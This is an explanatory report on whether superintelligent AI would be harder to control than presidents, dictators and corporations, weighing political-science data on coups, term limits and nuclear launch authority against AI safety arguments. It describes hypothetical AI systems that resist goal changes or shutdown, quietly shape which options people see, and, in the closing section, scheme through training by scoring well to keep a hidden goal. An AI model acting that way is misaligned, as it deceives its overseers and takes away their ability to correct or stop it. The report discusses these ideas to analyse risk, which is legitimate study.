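# Would superintelligent AI be harder to control than powerful people?

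## What is being compared, and what control means

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one. Many researchers argue that people could not understand or control such a system, and that this could lead to human extinction. A common reply is that presidents, dictators, corporations and states are hard to control too, and people live with them.

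In this comparison, a powerful human actor is any person or organisation whose decisions affect millions and who is hard to overrule, such as a head of state, a general, a company founder, a corporation or a government. Organisations count as human actors because people staff and run them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also counts nations and corporations as human, and adds that this need not mean they are harmless.

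Superintelligent AI is better pictured as many systems working at once than as one very clever individual. Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down. A president, by contrast, is one person with a limited number of working hours.

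In December 2026 the strongest AI systems, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Anthropic's Claude, guided by a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But AI systems do not yet outperform people across nearly all tasks. On a test using real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as a professional's 41.3% of the time (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

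### Principals, agents and two routes to good behaviour

In economics, a principal is a party that delegates a task, and an agent is the party that carries it out, perhaps with aims of its own. A president is the agent of the voters, and a chief executive is the agent of the shareholders. According to *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the control of superintelligence as a principal-agent problem, with humanity as the principal. His remedies either limit what the system can do or shape its goals. Banks use both kinds of remedy with tellers, by locking the vault and interviewing applicants carefully.

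In AI research, "agent" has a second meaning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for anything that observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. The paper proposes building AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Such a system would have little in common with a president, so this report compares powerful people only with AI systems that act.

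Control is the ability of overseers to understand, limit, overrule and stop an agent, and to change its aims. Alignment means that the agent's own aims match what its overseers want, so it behaves well without being forced. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute and argues against building superintelligence, distinguished the two in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025). Parents are aligned with their children but not controlled by them. An employee may disagree with the chief executive about nearly everything and still follow orders. A benevolent dictator is aligned with citizens but not controlled by them, and constitutions exist largely so that citizens do not have to rely on a ruler's benevolence.

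### The five parts of control

Researchers have not settled on a definition of control over AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control and found them too diverse to yield a common one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", wording that does not mention understanding the model.

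Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* (2025) gives a fuller list that also applies easily to people. Aguirre says "meaningful human control" requires comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. A prime minister can serve as the human example. The AI example can be a case that Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, put to Aguirre, in which someone connects a language model to their email, bank account and social media, tells it to make money, and goes to sleep.

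| Part of control | Over a prime minister | Over the overnight AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility: overseers can tell what the agent is doing and why | Parliament questions the prime minister, and auditors check the answers against the files | The owner wakes to a log of 20,000 actions and can work out what they were for |
| Goal modification: overseers can change what the agent is trying to achieve | The governing party makes the prime minister drop one tax policy and pursue another | The owner replaces "make money" with "pay off my debts", and the agent really does switch |
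| Behavioural boundaries: some actions are off limits | The law forbids spending that parliament has not approved | The bank's software rejects any transfer above a fixed sum |
| Decision override: overseers can reverse a particular choice | A court strikes down a decree | The owner cancels a purchase before it goes through |
| Emergency shutdown: overseers can stop the agent altogether | Parliament votes no confidence, and the prime minister leaves office | The owner revokes the agent's passwords and stops the program, along with any copies |

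People can formally hold some of these powers, most clearly the power to override, and still have little control. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes "agenda control" as the subtlest way for AI to gain influence. The AI casts no vote, but it shapes the options that people see, and they never learn what it left out. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule an AI's recommendations.

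Company law has a human version of the problem. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a law blog at Columbia University, recounts a 1939 Delaware case about Charles Guth, the president and chairman of the company Loft. Guth claimed that Loft's board had allowed him to develop Pepsi-Cola for himself. The judge found any such approval ineffective because Guth controlled the company. He held only about 11% of the stock, but that was enough for control when combined with his two offices.

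Shutdown also involves more than turning a system off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and for the agent to be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Reversal is the hardest of these. After a prime minister loses office, their laws stay in force until someone repeals them, and stopping an AI agent does not bring back money it has sent abroad.

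### The argument from uncontrollability

Writers put the case for worry in many ways. Most versions reduce to four premises:

1. People may build a superintelligence.
2. Its aims may differ from what people want.
3. People could not understand it, or correct it, well enough to stop it acting on those aims.
4. The result could be catastrophic, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human power over the future.

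*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, argues for premise 2 from how developers make modern AI. They set up a training process that grows the system, and they have no dependable way to give it a chosen goal or to check that it has that goal. For premise 3, MIRI argues that an agent pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of it if people change the goal or switch the agent off, so a capable agent has a reason to prevent both, even without a fear of death. Aguirre supports premise 3 by pointing to the gap in ability, which he compares to the gap between a company and a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of its speed. Carlsmith's contrast between AI and a nuclear accident bears on premise 4. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against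 the people trying to contain it.

Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. Carlsmith divides the argument more finely, into six premises. In 2021 he put the chance that all six would be true by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The two estimates answer somewhat different questions, but much of the gap probably comes from disagreement over premises 2 and 3 above, which concern how hard it would be to give such a system the right aims or to correct it afterwards.

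People sometimes skip premise 2 when they make the argument aloud. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks debates about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found 14 chains from 12 speakers that include misaligned goals, and 6 chains from 4 speakers that go straight from a gap in intelligence to a loss of control. The shorter chain proves less, because a superintelligence beyond human control could still have good aims, which would leave people in the position of small children with good parents. Aguirre accepts this, and so thinks human survival would probably depend on alignment.

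People could also lose control without the AI seizing it. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people hand it most of the decisions that matter, and with them control of the future. The page's main counterargument is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them. That is true of route planners and chess programs, which act only when someone uses them, but it is weaker evidence about systems that act for weeks without consulting anyone.

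### Four replies that people run together

The simplest form of the reply is that we already live with agents we cannot fully control. People who give this reply can accept the first three premises but deny the step to premise 4, from uncontrolled to catastrophic. They can point to a long record of coexistence with such agents, including corporations, the example that Katja Grace of AI Impacts prefers. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents tend to cooperate with or avoid one another, so even a misaligned AI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans. The weakness of this argument is that it requires both sides to be powerful. Bengio and colleagues argue that deals between people hold when neither party can be sure of winning a fight, and that people may have no such balance with a sufficiently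 intelligent and autonomous AI.

Another reply is that people routinely obey bosses less able than themselves. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes this point about leaders whose staff are smarter than they are. This is an objection to premise 3, or at least to the idea that superior ability is enough to put an agent beyond correction. It can become a denial of premise 2, depending on why the staff obey. They may obey because they could lose their jobs, which is control, or because they believe in the work, which is alignment. Evidence about staff who fear losing their jobs does not show that AI will resemble staff who believe in the work.

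The claim that AI is easier to control than people contradicts premise 3. Developers can copy a model, test it thousands of times, retrain it and inspect every number inside it, and nobody can do any of that to a general. Even Aguirre, in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, says in a note that "getting people to behave is even harder" than alignment. An objector in *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* answers that a mind more intelligent than ours would remain a black box, and that its values could drift as its intelligence grew without any human noticing. The objection has force, because developers can inspect a model's numbers without understanding them, but the objector doesn't show that such a mind would remain opaque.

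*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a variant of this claim that focuses on the AI's surroundings. It argues that the imminent danger comes from how much critical infrastructure a system controls, regardless of its intelligence, and that physical keys and rules requiring several people's approval would slow even a superintelligence. It acknowledges that purely digital settings, such as machine-speed financial transfers, may have no such physical barrier.

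The last reply is that the real danger is people who command AI, which is a different but useful subject. This need not contradict any of the four premises. On this view, catastrophe can happen even if premises 2 and 3 are false, because an AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant has the aims its owner wants and accepts every correction. In an April 2025 talk, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer. He thinks many people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk as a result.

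If presidents are hard to control and AI is easy to control, then a president with a superintelligence is a much bigger problem than a president without one. AI's greater obedience is therefore a poor reassurance, because it makes the people who command the AI more dangerous.

### Perfect control and comparative control

Knowing whether people can perfectly control a superintelligence does not settle whether it would be less controllable than a president, because that also depends on how controllable a president is.

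The standard argument that perfect control of AI is impossible comes from Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that Yampolskiy uses a simple example to show that "explicit control", in which a machine follows direct orders, is impossible. The example is the order "Disobey!", which a machine violates whether it obeys or not. But a sergeant can give a private the same order, and armies still function. Since the proof rules out perfect control of anything that takes orders, we can't use it to determine whether an AI or a person is more dangerous.

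The five-part definition of control also needs care, because powerful people meet it only in part. No parliament can read a prime minister's mind, and a party that forces a change of policy has not changed what its leader wants. Showing that a superintelligence would also fall short of the definition would therefore not show that AI would be harder to control. The common reply is right about this, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that all imperfect control ends in disaster, but not to someone who thinks control over a superintelligence would be far weaker than control over people. Aguirre also holds this second view, arguing that very smart people are "more-or-less manageable", while a person controlling a superintelligence would be like a fern controlling General Motors.

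Comparing AI with powerful people requires treating loss of control as a matter of degree. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the older literature mostly treated it as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, while newer work treats it as varying in severity and over time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* sets out a scale based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A deviation is low on both, a bounded loss of control is high in severity but low in persistence, and a strict loss of control is high on both. The scale also applies to people. A president who sends troops against protesters and is out of office within the month is an example of a bounded loss, and a dictatorship that lasts for generations comes close to a strict one.

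To judge the reply, we can first ask how often the checks on powerful people fail. These include elections, courts, rivals, the need for willing staff, and death. We can then ask how well each would work on a superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a practical test, which is whether those responsible have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. A check that gives overseers all three against a president may give them only one or two against a machine. The consequences of failure also matter, because two agents can be equally hard to control but differ enormously in how much harm they do once control is lost, and in whether anyone can undo it.

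## How powerful people are held in check, and how often it fails

Rulers depend on other people to collect taxes, guard borders and arrest opponents, and most checks on rulers exist because those people can stop doing so. Elections and term limits also work only if enough people act on them. Ageing and death limit a ruler's power without anyone having to act. Political scientists have counted how often several of these checks succeed, mostly for national leaders, who are better documented than generals or company founders.

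### Supporters who can withdraw

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain when a leader's supporters desert. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, start from two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a fair election, the winning coalition is a large share of the voters. In a dictatorship with rigged elections, the selectorate may include every adult, while the winning coalition is some generals, police chiefs and party bosses.

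Leaders pay for support with public goods, such as roads, which benefit everyone, and private goods, such as import licences, which go only to their coalition of supporters. If a leader buys g units of public goods at price p and gives each of W supporters x in private goods, total spending is M = pg + Wx. Private goods are a cheap way to buy loyalty when W is small, but when W runs to millions they cost too much and the leader does better by spending on public goods.

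Now suppose a rival invites one of the dictator's generals to change sides. If the rival wins, he will need only W people out of S candidates, so the general's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is about W/S. An established leader has already got rid of the supporters he distrusted, which makes the general's present place nearly safe. The leader's advantage over the rival is then roughly:

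δ × (1 − W/S) × (value of being inside the coalition − value of being outside it)

Here δ is the weight that supporters put on the future. If the dictator needs the support of 1,000 people from a selectorate of a million, a defector has a one in a thousand chance of keeping his place, and if he loses it, he loses nearly everything he gets from the regime. If a leader needs 500,000 out of a million, the chance is one in two, and a defector who loses his place still benefits from public goods such as roads.

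The theory therefore predicts that a ruler who needs more people is more restrained by that need. Machines that could do the work of soldiers and officials would further reduce the number of people a ruler needs. The same pattern holds for taxpayers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that when income from natural resources was higher by 10% of a country's economy, the leader's risk of removal was about 17% lower. This is plausibly because a ruler who can sell oil has less need of taxpayers.

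Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory on *Archigos*, the political scientists Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza's database of how national leaders since 1875 entered and left office. The two extended it to the end of 2016, coded how leaders died, and scored the size of each country's winning coalition in five steps from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). Other researchers have criticised these scores, so the two also ran their core analysis with a standard measure of democracy.

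| How leaders left office | Smallest coalitions | Middle of the scale | Largest coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By regular means, such as losing an election or retiring | 24% | 61% | 95% |
| By irregular means, such as a coup or revolution | 46% | 21% | 1% |
| By dying in office | 13% | 12% | 3% |
| Through a foreign power | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Median time in office | 2.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |
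| Mean time in office | 5.2 years | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |

The percentages fall short of 100 because some leaders fit none of the four categories.

The typical autocrat in these data lasts little more than two years. The mean is over five because a minority stay for decades. Leaders with small coalitions are the most likely to lose office in their first year and the most likely to still be in office after ten. In the researchers' statistical model, a democratic leader's risk of removal stays nearly constant over time, while an autocrat's falls steeply. By the time an autocrat has shown what he is like, the people around him are usually much less able or willing to remove him.

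### Rivals and coups

When the rules offer no way to remove a leader, a rival can try force. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events, checked the doubtful ones against news archives, and excluded rumours, riots, rebel offensives and foreign invasions. They counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states. In 227 of those attempts (49.7%), the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup counts as a failure because the officials deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

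Coups have become rarer since the 1960s, but they still happen. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses an update of the same data, reports 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. Within eight weeks in late 2025, soldiers deposed the governments of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to depose Benin's, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025). Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned that substantial revisions to the data were coming.

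The one-in-two success rate of coup attempts overstates how well coups hold rulers in check, because it leaves out every plot that the police broke up early and every general who decided not to try. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of attempts, but in only 41% of cases once the known conspiracies are included, and nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts also average only seven or eight a year worldwide.

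A coup can also remove a ruler without restraining power. The new ruler may be worse, and the fight over the succession may do more harm than the old ruler did. The conflict that followed Sudan's 2021 coup has displaced over 15 million people, according to the UNDP (2026). Sitting leaders also use similar methods. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 "self-coups", in which the chief executive seized extra power.

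### Elections, courts and term limits

Elections do the same job with much less disruption, and where the winning coalition is largest, nearly all leaders leave by the rules. But holding elections does not guarantee that leaders can be voted out. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, point out that 93% of autocracies between 1946 and 2008 had constitutions, and that autocratic leaders had a legislature 85% of the time. Mexico's ruling party held the presidency for decades, winning every election with the help of bought votes and a compliant press. Its eleven presidents each left on time, so the rules restrained individual presidents fairly well but did little to restrain the party.

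Term limits give the clearest test of whether rules can constrain a president who wants to stay in office. Versteeg and colleagues looked at every country with presidential term limits since 2000, excluding some very small or unusual ones, and found 234 dates in 106 countries on which a president's final term was due to end. For each country, they wrote a memo on what the president did as the date approached. They counted an attempt to stay if the president took formal action, such as starting to amend the constitution, or concrete steps that caused serious unrest, but not if he only joked about a third term.

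About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay on, and about half did so outside the strongest democracies. There were 60 attempts, and 40 of them succeeded. Nobody simply ignored the constitution. Presidents used these methods instead:

| Main method | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
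| Install a successor and govern through him | 6 | 33% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

Courts did little to stop presidents who tried to stay past their term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked Álvaro Uribe's second extension in 2010, is the only national court in the study that stopped an attempt. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30% of the successful cases, the courts helped the president stay. Most of the other attempts failed because the public resisted, as in Burkina Faso and Paraguay, where protesters set fire to the legislature. But resistance did not stop Paul Biya of Cameroon from removing his term limit in 2008. His forces killed dozens of people in the riots, and the amendments that removed the limit also protected him from impeachment for almost anything he did.

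About two-thirds of presidents who reach their term limit leave without a fight, which is a good record for a written rule. But presidents who decide to fight the limit usually win. Choosing leaders carefully at the start offers only some protection, since 46 of the 60 attempts to stay in power came from leaders who had first gained it through democratic elections.

Impeachment has a similar gap between the formal power and its use. The US Senate has never convicted a president, but Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 because he expected it to convict him. The threat worked because senators from his own party had read the evidence and were ready to act on it.

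Publicity helps people act together against a ruler, though it doesn't remove one by itself. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that amendments fail more often than subtler methods partly because their visibility gives opponents something to rally against. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba's allies drafted a bill to let him stay in office, but he gave up the day before it was due in parliament because he realised he might lose. A request to a friendly court attracts less attention. Publicity depends on somebody noticing what the ruler is doing and explaining it to others while they can still respond.

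### Ageing, illness and death

Death is the only check that eventually works on every ruler, and the expectation of it weakens supporters' loyalty beforehand. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards. If h is the chance that the leader lives through the next period, a supporter's chance of keeping a place is h + (1 − h) × W/S. The general in the earlier example is almost certain to keep his place under a healthy dictator. If he thinks the dictator has only an even chance of surviving, his own chance falls to about a half, and a rival's offer starts to look attractive.

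To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to separate leaders with chronic illnesses, which close supporters would probably have noticed, from leaders who died suddenly. A leader close to death from a chronic illness faced nearly four times a healthy leader's risk of removal by people in his own country. A leader close to another kind of natural death faced about two and a half times the healthy leader's risk. They cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 as chronically ill rulers whose supporters stood aside when crowds rose up.

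In these data, economic growth rose as chronically ill leaders approached death, which is evidence against the idea that sick leaders fall because they govern badly. It also fits the theory's prediction that they spend more to keep supporters loyal. The evidence is weaker for coups and revolutions taken separately, where the effect of chronic illness just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Because leaders try to hide their illnesses, the researchers also had to infer what supporters knew from what doctors and journalists reported later.

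Death ends a ruler's power, but the regime sometimes survives. In North Korea, Kim Il-sung's power passed to his son in 1994 and to his grandson in 2011. More often, the successor needs new allies and changes policy. Within three years of Stalin's death in 1953, his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, had denounced Stalin's crimes and released many prisoners.

### Rulers whom no check stopped in time

The averages obscure the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk. Stalin's famines, executions and labour camps killed millions over two decades, and he died in office. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions between 1958 and 1962. Senior colleagues then reversed many of his policies, but Mao purged them in the Cultural Revolution a few years later and kept power until he died in 1976.

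Adolf Hitler came to power through elections and a legal appointment, then used new laws to suppress the opposition. German officers tried to kill him with a bomb in July 1944 but failed, and the war and the murder of Europe's Jews went on until foreign armies reached Berlin. Pol Pot's government killed between one and a half and two million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people in less than four years, before Vietnam invaded and overthrew it.

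None of these men was much cleverer than the people around him. Their subjects outnumbered them by millions, and many wanted them gone. The rulers were protected because each opponent would have had to act first, at great personal risk, without knowing who else would join in. Informers and purges maintained that risk and uncertainty. A great many people died under these rulers, which is a fair reply to the argument that people already live with dictators.

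*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* uses a scale of severity and persistence. These cases are close to the top for severity but lower for persistence, because each ended within a human lifetime, through the ruler's death or a foreign army. The domestic checks that most of the political science literature covers did not end any of them.

### Who can stop a nuclear launch

These rulers needed years, and thousands of helpers, to kill millions of people. A US president could do it within an hour, with far fewer helpers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. He can ask for advice, but he does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, and neither can overrule him.

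The president's control over the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a check on generals. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) describes how the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff approved the July 1945 order to bomb Japan, which President Harry Truman had little part in drafting. Truman took control of any further use in August, and in 1948 the National Security Council put the president's authority in writing. The Defense Department reaffirmed that authority in 2024, although 61% of Americans in a 2023 poll were uncomfortable with it.

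The US procedure for launching nuclear weapons favours speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine perhaps half that, so a president who wanted to retaliate before it landed might have less than ten minutes to decide. An aide who stays close to the president carries a case with prepared war plans. The president chooses one, proves his identity with codes from a card, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system is "not designed to debate the decision". The president has the same authority to strike first, even though no incoming missile then limits the time to decide.

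There are some formal checks on a president's power to order a nuclear strike. The codes confirm that the order comes from the president, which guards against impostors and rogue officers but not against a president who is drunk, deluded or wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that past reforms were mostly meant to prevent unauthorised launches, while current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike. Officers must obey only legal orders, and the laws of war require an attack to be necessary and proportionate. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

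A conference also takes place before any launch. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, described it to Congress in a memo, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (2021). The defence secretary, the chairman, lawyers and others verify the order, inform the president fully and discuss whether the attack would be legal and proportionate. They can argue with the president but have no vote.

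Officials seem to have added an informal check twice. In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger feared that Nixon had become unstable. In Time's (2014) version, he told the military to disregard White House orders unless he or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had cleared them.

Schlesinger's own account is narrower. The Pentagon's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, quotes him as saying that officers were not to act on any White House order that had not come through him, and were to send it to him instead. He said he wanted to protect the chain of command. Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon, was furious to learn that Schlesinger himself had told reporters about the instruction, and called his conduct "inexcusable".

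The order may have had no effect, and Schlesinger may not have given it in the form he described. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story rests on his word, with no documents or other officials to support it. Messages to commanders in Nixon's last days urged vigilance and promised loyalty to the new president, and former officers who read them later found them needless or insulting. The closing chapter of the OSD Historical Office's official history accepts more of the story, crediting Schlesinger with making sure that Nixon gave the military no improper orders.

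The second episode came on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, phoned Milley to ask whether President Donald Trump could launch nuclear weapons. By Milley's account, he assured her that the procedures ruled out an illegal or accidental launch. He then gathered senior officers to review those procedures, and told the acting defence secretary about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to change the process or to put himself in the chain of command.

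In the version told by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, whose book The Japan Times (2021) describes, Milley told the officers to consult him before carrying out any order to attack, had each of them agree aloud, and regarded their answers as an oath. Both accounts describe a meeting, but they differ on whether Milley added anything to the existing rules. The difference matters, as Greenberg and Jacobson (2021) explain in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, because the chairman is outside the chain of command, although Defense Department guidelines make him part of the discussion before a launch. He would therefore be doing his job by reminding officers of the guidelines, but exceeding it by claiming a veto.

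Milley also called his Chinese counterpart that day, as he had in October, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. He testified that the calls were coordinated with the defence secretary's staff and that he was certain Trump intended no such attack, according to Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021).

Neither president ordered a launch, so nobody knows whether the informal checks would have held. Those checks relied on a few people who knew the president, could tell an alarming order from a reasonable one, and had days to prepare. In a real missile alert, those people would have had minutes. No president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but presidents' own caution and the fear of retaliation explain that at least as well as anything their subordinates could have done.

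### What each check needs

Some of these checks work only if the people applying them are roughly as able as the ruler they restrain. Those people have to understand what the ruler is doing, keep a plan secret from him, or do his job after he is gone. Other checks work because the ruler is outnumbered or mortal, so a cleverer ruler would face them too. The last column of this list is a judgement, and several checks depend partly on comparable ability and partly on the ruler being outnumbered or mortal.

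| Check | How it restrains a ruler | How well it works | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by soldiers, officials and taxpayers | They stop fighting, working or paying | Strong if the ruler needs many supporters, weak if he needs few | **Numbers**, provided the ruler cannot trick people into carrying on |
| Rivals and coups | An insider gathers allies and takes over | About half of open attempts succeed | **Rough equality**, to hide the plot and replace the ruler |
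| Elections | Voters choose somebody else | Very well in strong democracies, poorly in autocracies | **Rough equality**, to judge the ruler's record, and numbers to enforce the result |
| Courts and impeachment | Judges or legislators examine the evidence and overrule or remove the ruler | Courts rarely stop a determined president | **Rough equality**, to follow the evidence |
| Term limits | Power ends on a fixed date | Most presidents comply, but two-thirds of attempts to evade the limit succeed | **Numbers**, since anyone can read a calendar and crowds do most of the enforcing |
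| Publicity | People learn what the ruler is doing and act together | Nobody has a reliable count | **Rough equality**, to discover and explain it in time |
| Colleagues who question an order | They delay it, argue or refuse | Untested in 1974 and 2021 | **Rough equality**, and enough time |
| Foreign armies | They defeat the ruler's forces | They removed about 2% of leaders, including some of the worst | **Numbers**, and comparable weapons |
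| Ageing, illness and death | Supporters drift away, and then the ruler dies | Certain, but often decades late | **Biology** |

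## Whether overseers can understand what they oversee

Courts, voters and rivals can act against a ruler only after somebody has worked out what the ruler is doing. When the ruler is a person, overseers have a lot of information to work from. They share the ruler's psychology, so they know roughly how ambition, fear and vanity affect people. A new president usually has a decades-long record of votes, debts, friendships and broken promises. Colleagues see how he behaves in private, and some of them talk to reporters. James Schlesinger had worked in Richard Nixon's administration for five years before he began to worry about Nixon's state of mind.

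People still misjudge leaders badly. The Bolshevik leaders who made Stalin general secretary in 1922 had known him for years but had no way to look inside his mind and check what he was planning. He later had most of them killed.

An AI model has no childhood and no old friends, but its developers can do something close to opening the skull.

### The case that AI is easier to know and to shape

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that this access makes AI far easier to control than people. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes their essay at length and disputes much of it.

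Belrose and Pope call the human brain a "black box" because parents and teachers can only influence it from outside, through rewards, punishments and role models. These methods work surprisingly well, since most people absorb the values of their culture, but they are unreliable, and some children rebel by doing the opposite of what they are told. Belrose and Pope call an AI model a "white box" because developers can see and change everything in it.

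A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, a program measures the error L in the model's answers. For each weight w, it calculates how much L would change if w rose slightly, and then adjusts the weight:

new w = old w − η × (change in L per unit change in w)

Here η is a small step size. Developers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent would also tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the parts of the network that held the plan could improve performance more if they were used for the task.

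The contrast with people holds across the main ways of influencing an agent:

| Way of influencing an agent | A president | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the agent sees and hears | Advisers choose briefings and lobbyists make offers, but the president remembers who lied | Developers choose the input, try thousands of versions, and wipe the memory between attempts |
| Training | Upbringing, school and a career, mostly over before anyone considered him for office | Developers choose the data and the reward for each action, and can retrain the model later |
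| Acting directly on the mind | Drugs and alcohol, which are crude and mostly illegal | Researchers can strengthen or suppress activity inside the network as it works |

Research on controlling AI should also move faster than research on controlling people. Researchers can restore a model to the same state after each experiment, and models have no legal right to refuse to take part. A method that works on one copy of a model works on millions, which could justify spending $50 million to develop it, while spending that much on a way to control one official would make little sense. Some of the present difficulty may come from inexperience, since people have had thousands of years to learn to manage one another and only a few to learn to manage language models.

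This is a serious reason to think AI is easier to control than people. A parliament would have much less to fear from prime ministers if it could copy them, test the copies in 10,000 staged crises and retrain the originals.

### Changing a mind without understanding it

Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, wants everyone to drop the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts. First, developers can view every weight in a model and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody can do even to a mouse's brain. Second, if a model reliably answers "apple", it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, an aeroplane's designers can probably find out fairly quickly why it keeps pitching left in thin air.

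Pope partly agrees. A critic in *quick takes on ai is easy to control* objected that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them. Pope answered that the white-box argument is about how well developers can shape a model and has almost nothing to do with understanding it. They can shape it with no idea of how it works inside.

So the argument supports one part of control, changing an agent's aims, but doesn't show that the agent is any easier to understand. Developers who can't understand the changed agent need another way to check whether the change worked.

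But L measures only what the model does in training. Suppose a model has a goal its developers would hate, and has worked out that it will keep this goal only if it scores well. If it gives the right answer every time, L is about as low as it can go, and the formula has almost nothing left to correct. Training would make such a model better at scoring well without changing its reason for doing so. The scheming produces the good scores, so it isn't wasted effort that gradient descent would redirect.

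Defenders of the white-box argument reply that training favours short routes through the network. Behaving well takes a shorter route than behaving well now in order to get something else later, so training should find the honest version first. This is plausible for simple behaviour but less reassuring for a system whose value lies in long chains of planning, because such a system already has most of the machinery that scheming needs. Byrnes adds that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so at least one kind of learning system can leave hidden aims in place.

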